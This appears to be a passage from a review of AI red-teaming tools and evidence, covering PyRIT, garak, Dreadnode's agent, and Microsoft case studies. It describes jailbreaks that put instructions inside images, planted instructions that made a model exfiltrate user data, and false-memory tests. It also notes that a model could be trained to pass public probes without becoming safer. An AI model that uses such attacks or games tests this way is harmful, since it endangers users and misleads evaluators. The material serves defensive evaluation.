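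The team tested an application that used generative AI to process videos and ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. A tester uploaded a specially written playlist file that made the server send requests to internal addresses outsiders can't reach. The service's reply included details of those internal systems. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

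A prompt scanner would have missed this flaw, because the language model plays no part in it. An ordinary vulnerability scanner can flag an old version of FFmpeg, so the discovery didn't necessarily need unusual human insight, but someone has to think to run that scanner on a product that people regard as an AI system.

**Text inside a picture.** In the other case, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text. After trying a variety of techniques, the testers found that it often complied when they put the instructions on an image. PyRIT can turn text into an image automatically, so teams can routinely test every later model for this weakness. The paper gives no rates beyond "usually" and "often", so readers can't compare this model with others.

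### An outside evaluation of PyRIT for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, evaluated PyRIT together with the OWASP AI Exchange, a project that publishes guidance on AI security. The testers ran PyRIT in an isolated environment and connected it to GPT-4 and to OpenAI models on Azure. They wrote scripts to try to make a model keep administrator rights it should have lost, adopt a new goal or accept a false memory. Their report of June 2026 rates PyRIT's features:

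| Task | PyRIT's support |
|---|---|
| Sending many prompts, holding multi-turn conversations, disguising requests, scoring and logging | Full |
| Testing whether an agent misuses its tools | Partial: PyRIT reads what the model writes about a tool but doesn't see the call |
| Testing behaviour over long tasks | Partial: nothing built in detects gradual changes |
| Tracking an agent's internal state | None |
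| Testing several agents that work together | None |

The Alliance also gives percentages, such as 95% or more for core red teaming and 40% for validating a whole agent system. It doesn't explain how it calculated them, so they are best read as opinions. The findings contain no attack success rates, so a team can use them to check whether PyRIT has a feature but not to judge how well the feature works.

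The memory test shows why the missing features matter. The scripts include a false claim that an administrator gave the model extra rights in the past. A scorer checks whether the model refuses to act on this claim, but the test never writes it to a real memory store. A working agent might refuse, save the claim anyway and act on it a week later, and the test would still record a failed attack. The Alliance acknowledges that the roles, memories and permissions in these tests are simulated.

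Some of the criticisms may be out of date. The testers stored their results in DuckDB. Microsoft's current user guide doesn't list that database as an option, which suggests they used an older version of PyRIT. The complaint about too few ready-made scenarios is weaker now that PyRIT can start several with one command. The Alliance's remark that PyRIT may be too complex for beginners closely matches what Alex Polyakov, who runs the security company Adversa AI, told Help Net Security in 2024, and doesn't seem to come from watching beginners use the tool.

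It is still fair to criticize the tools for gaps in observing what an agent does. A team can write a scorer that checks a mailbox or a payment log, but that takes engineering work and knowledge of the agent. The Alliance adds that many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so teams have to find an attacker model that will write them well.

A related gap, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), is that garak, PyRIT and promptfoo don't inspect the code that connects agents to their tools. This is correct, but the paper promotes AI-Infra-Guard, which does inspect that code, so the features it compares naturally favour that tool.

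### garak before a model release

NVIDIA uses garak to test its own models. In its safety framework, a public policy on severe AI risks, the company ranks a garak scan among its highest-priority checks before releasing a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed this policy and those of 11 other companies against 65 criteria, and gave NVIDIA 0% for open-ended red teaming by outside experts.

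The criterion measures how a company looks for risks that nobody has listed yet. garak tests for weaknesses its developers already know about, so even a perfect scan wouldn't meet the criterion. Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on finding unknown risks. The assessment rates written commitments, and NVIDIA may do more testing than its policy describes.

A scan before release can still catch a weakness that an earlier model didn't have. But garak's probes are public, and a developer could train a model to refuse those prompts without making it safer against others. So the company should keep some tests private. It should also decide before the scan which results would delay the release.

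In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed how AI companies use red teaming. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

### The claim of weeks reduced to hours

The strongest claim about saving time comes from *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, which Dreadnode published in May 2026. In the paper's one case study, the company's agent attacked Llama Scout for three hours, pursuing 68 goals involving harmful or biased content.

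The paper has no measured baseline for the "weeks" and acknowledges that it didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. It also says the case study was quick because it used a limited set of attacks and goals. In Dreadnode's internal experience, a full assessment takes days.

The success rate of about 85% needs correcting too. It is the share of attacks that produced a "finding" of any severity, 573 out of 674. The platform's own labels for the outcomes give a lower figure:

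| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

Jailbreaks and partial compliance add up to 421, so at least 152 of the 573 findings must be refusals, which is exactly the number of findings that the platform rated as low severity. Without them, the attack success rate falls from 85% to 62.5%. The 85% also can't be an average of the rates that the paper gives for individual attack methods, which are 96% for Tree of Attacks with Pruning and 100% for each of the other two. Those rates may count goals instead of attacks, but the paper doesn't say so.

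The same language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Such judges can overestimate severity, according to the paper, which gives no error rate for this one. Dreadnode's platform lets people correct the judge's verdicts.

All three authors work for Dreadnode, and using the agent requires access to the company's platform. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, the first author, also helped build Counterfit and PyRIT, so he knows how much work the older tools require. An agent plausibly saves much of the time spent writing scripts. The case study shows that a team can run a large jailbreak test in an afternoon, but it doesn't measure how much time the team saves in getting findings it can trust.

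### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Reports from practice also raise doubts about which attacks are worth simulating. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals defeat AI systems with simple tricks, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated algorithms. They reason that attackers pick the working method that takes the fewest resources, so defenders should prepare for such methods first.

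The researchers' conference slides summarise several kinds of evidence for this. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident involving gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined a security company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers looked more closely at 100 pages, they found old tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

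In a 2021 contest, participants tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, a difference in human effort that query counts don't measure.

None of this proves the claim in the title, and the researchers admit on their last slides that they can't prove it yet. The incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample includes only pages on which the detector was unsure. An attack that stops at the decision boundary, as HopSkipJump does, would probably appear in that sample. But if a gradient attack pushed a page well past the boundary, the detector would confidently classify the page as harmless, and nobody would send it to an expert.

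The case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, mostly support the argument when the attackers are real criminals. They include the ShadowRay intrusions and "LLMjacking", in which intruders used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victims' expense. Neither attack required computing gradients or writing a clever prompt. The catalogue also includes an attack that optimised a printed pattern to fool a face-recognition service, but MITRE's own red team carried it out as an exercise. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

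The argument is strongest for systems that outsiders can't examine. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also makes it about software that detects network intrusions, where attackers don't have the model's gradients and can't easily query the model. The argument is weaker at the edge, where anyone with the device can copy the model, as the researchers who attacked SafetyCore did.

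Attacks that don't use gradients can also be automated. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best one, in a search much like Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A team with little time should therefore start with attacks that take little effort, both manual and automated. Gradient attacks are worth the extra effort when the weights are public or stored on a customer's device, or when the team wants to know the worst case.

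### Where the reports still call for people

These accounts repeatedly describe four kinds of work as needing a person. The evidence is stronger for some than for others, and nearly all of it comes from teams describing their own work.

**Choosing what matters.** Bullwinkel and colleagues begin with the harm that a product could cause and work backwards to the attacks. The same language model could help write stories or summarise patient records, and a wrong answer does much more damage in a hospital, but a scanner sends the same prompts to both. Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and Dreadnode all leave a person to decide which harms matter, even though Dreadnode automates nearly all the later steps. A language model could suggest risks from a description of the product, but the company still has to decide which it can accept.

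Microsoft's team found that language models can reliably detect hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team brought in specialists to judge answers that neither it nor a model could assess. The phishing contest suggests that knowledge of a field or language also helps with attacking.

The evidence on languages is more mixed. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models had received safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. That result may not hold for languages with less training data. Translation also doesn't account for cultural differences, since a remark that is harmless in one country may be a serious insult or a political threat in another.

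In one operation, Microsoft's testers combined small flaws in an application. They first used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of its internal functions, then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. When the application ran the script, it sent out a user's private data. A scan that scored each step separately might have rated the first as minor and never tried the others.

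The team wrote these prompts by hand, but this is probably the weakest of the four arguments for using human testers, given how well ARTEMIS and adaptive search did compared with them. A company may still prefer to put a person in charge of such an attack, since one wrong step can damage a live system.

Some failures are hard to evaluate. In one case study, Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as users who had lost a relative or were thinking of harming themselves. A reply can avoid every forbidden word and still make such a person feel worse. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that separate acceptable replies from risky ones.

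In another case, the team asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without stating their gender. It generated 50 images per prompt, and people labelled the gender of each figure. Software could generate the images and probably do much of the labelling. The acceptable balance of men and women is a policy question, which the company has to settle before anyone can calculate a failure rate.

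People who judge harmful answers may have to read a great deal of disturbing material, a burden that tool comparisons leave out. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to let these people step away when they need to and to provide mental-health support.
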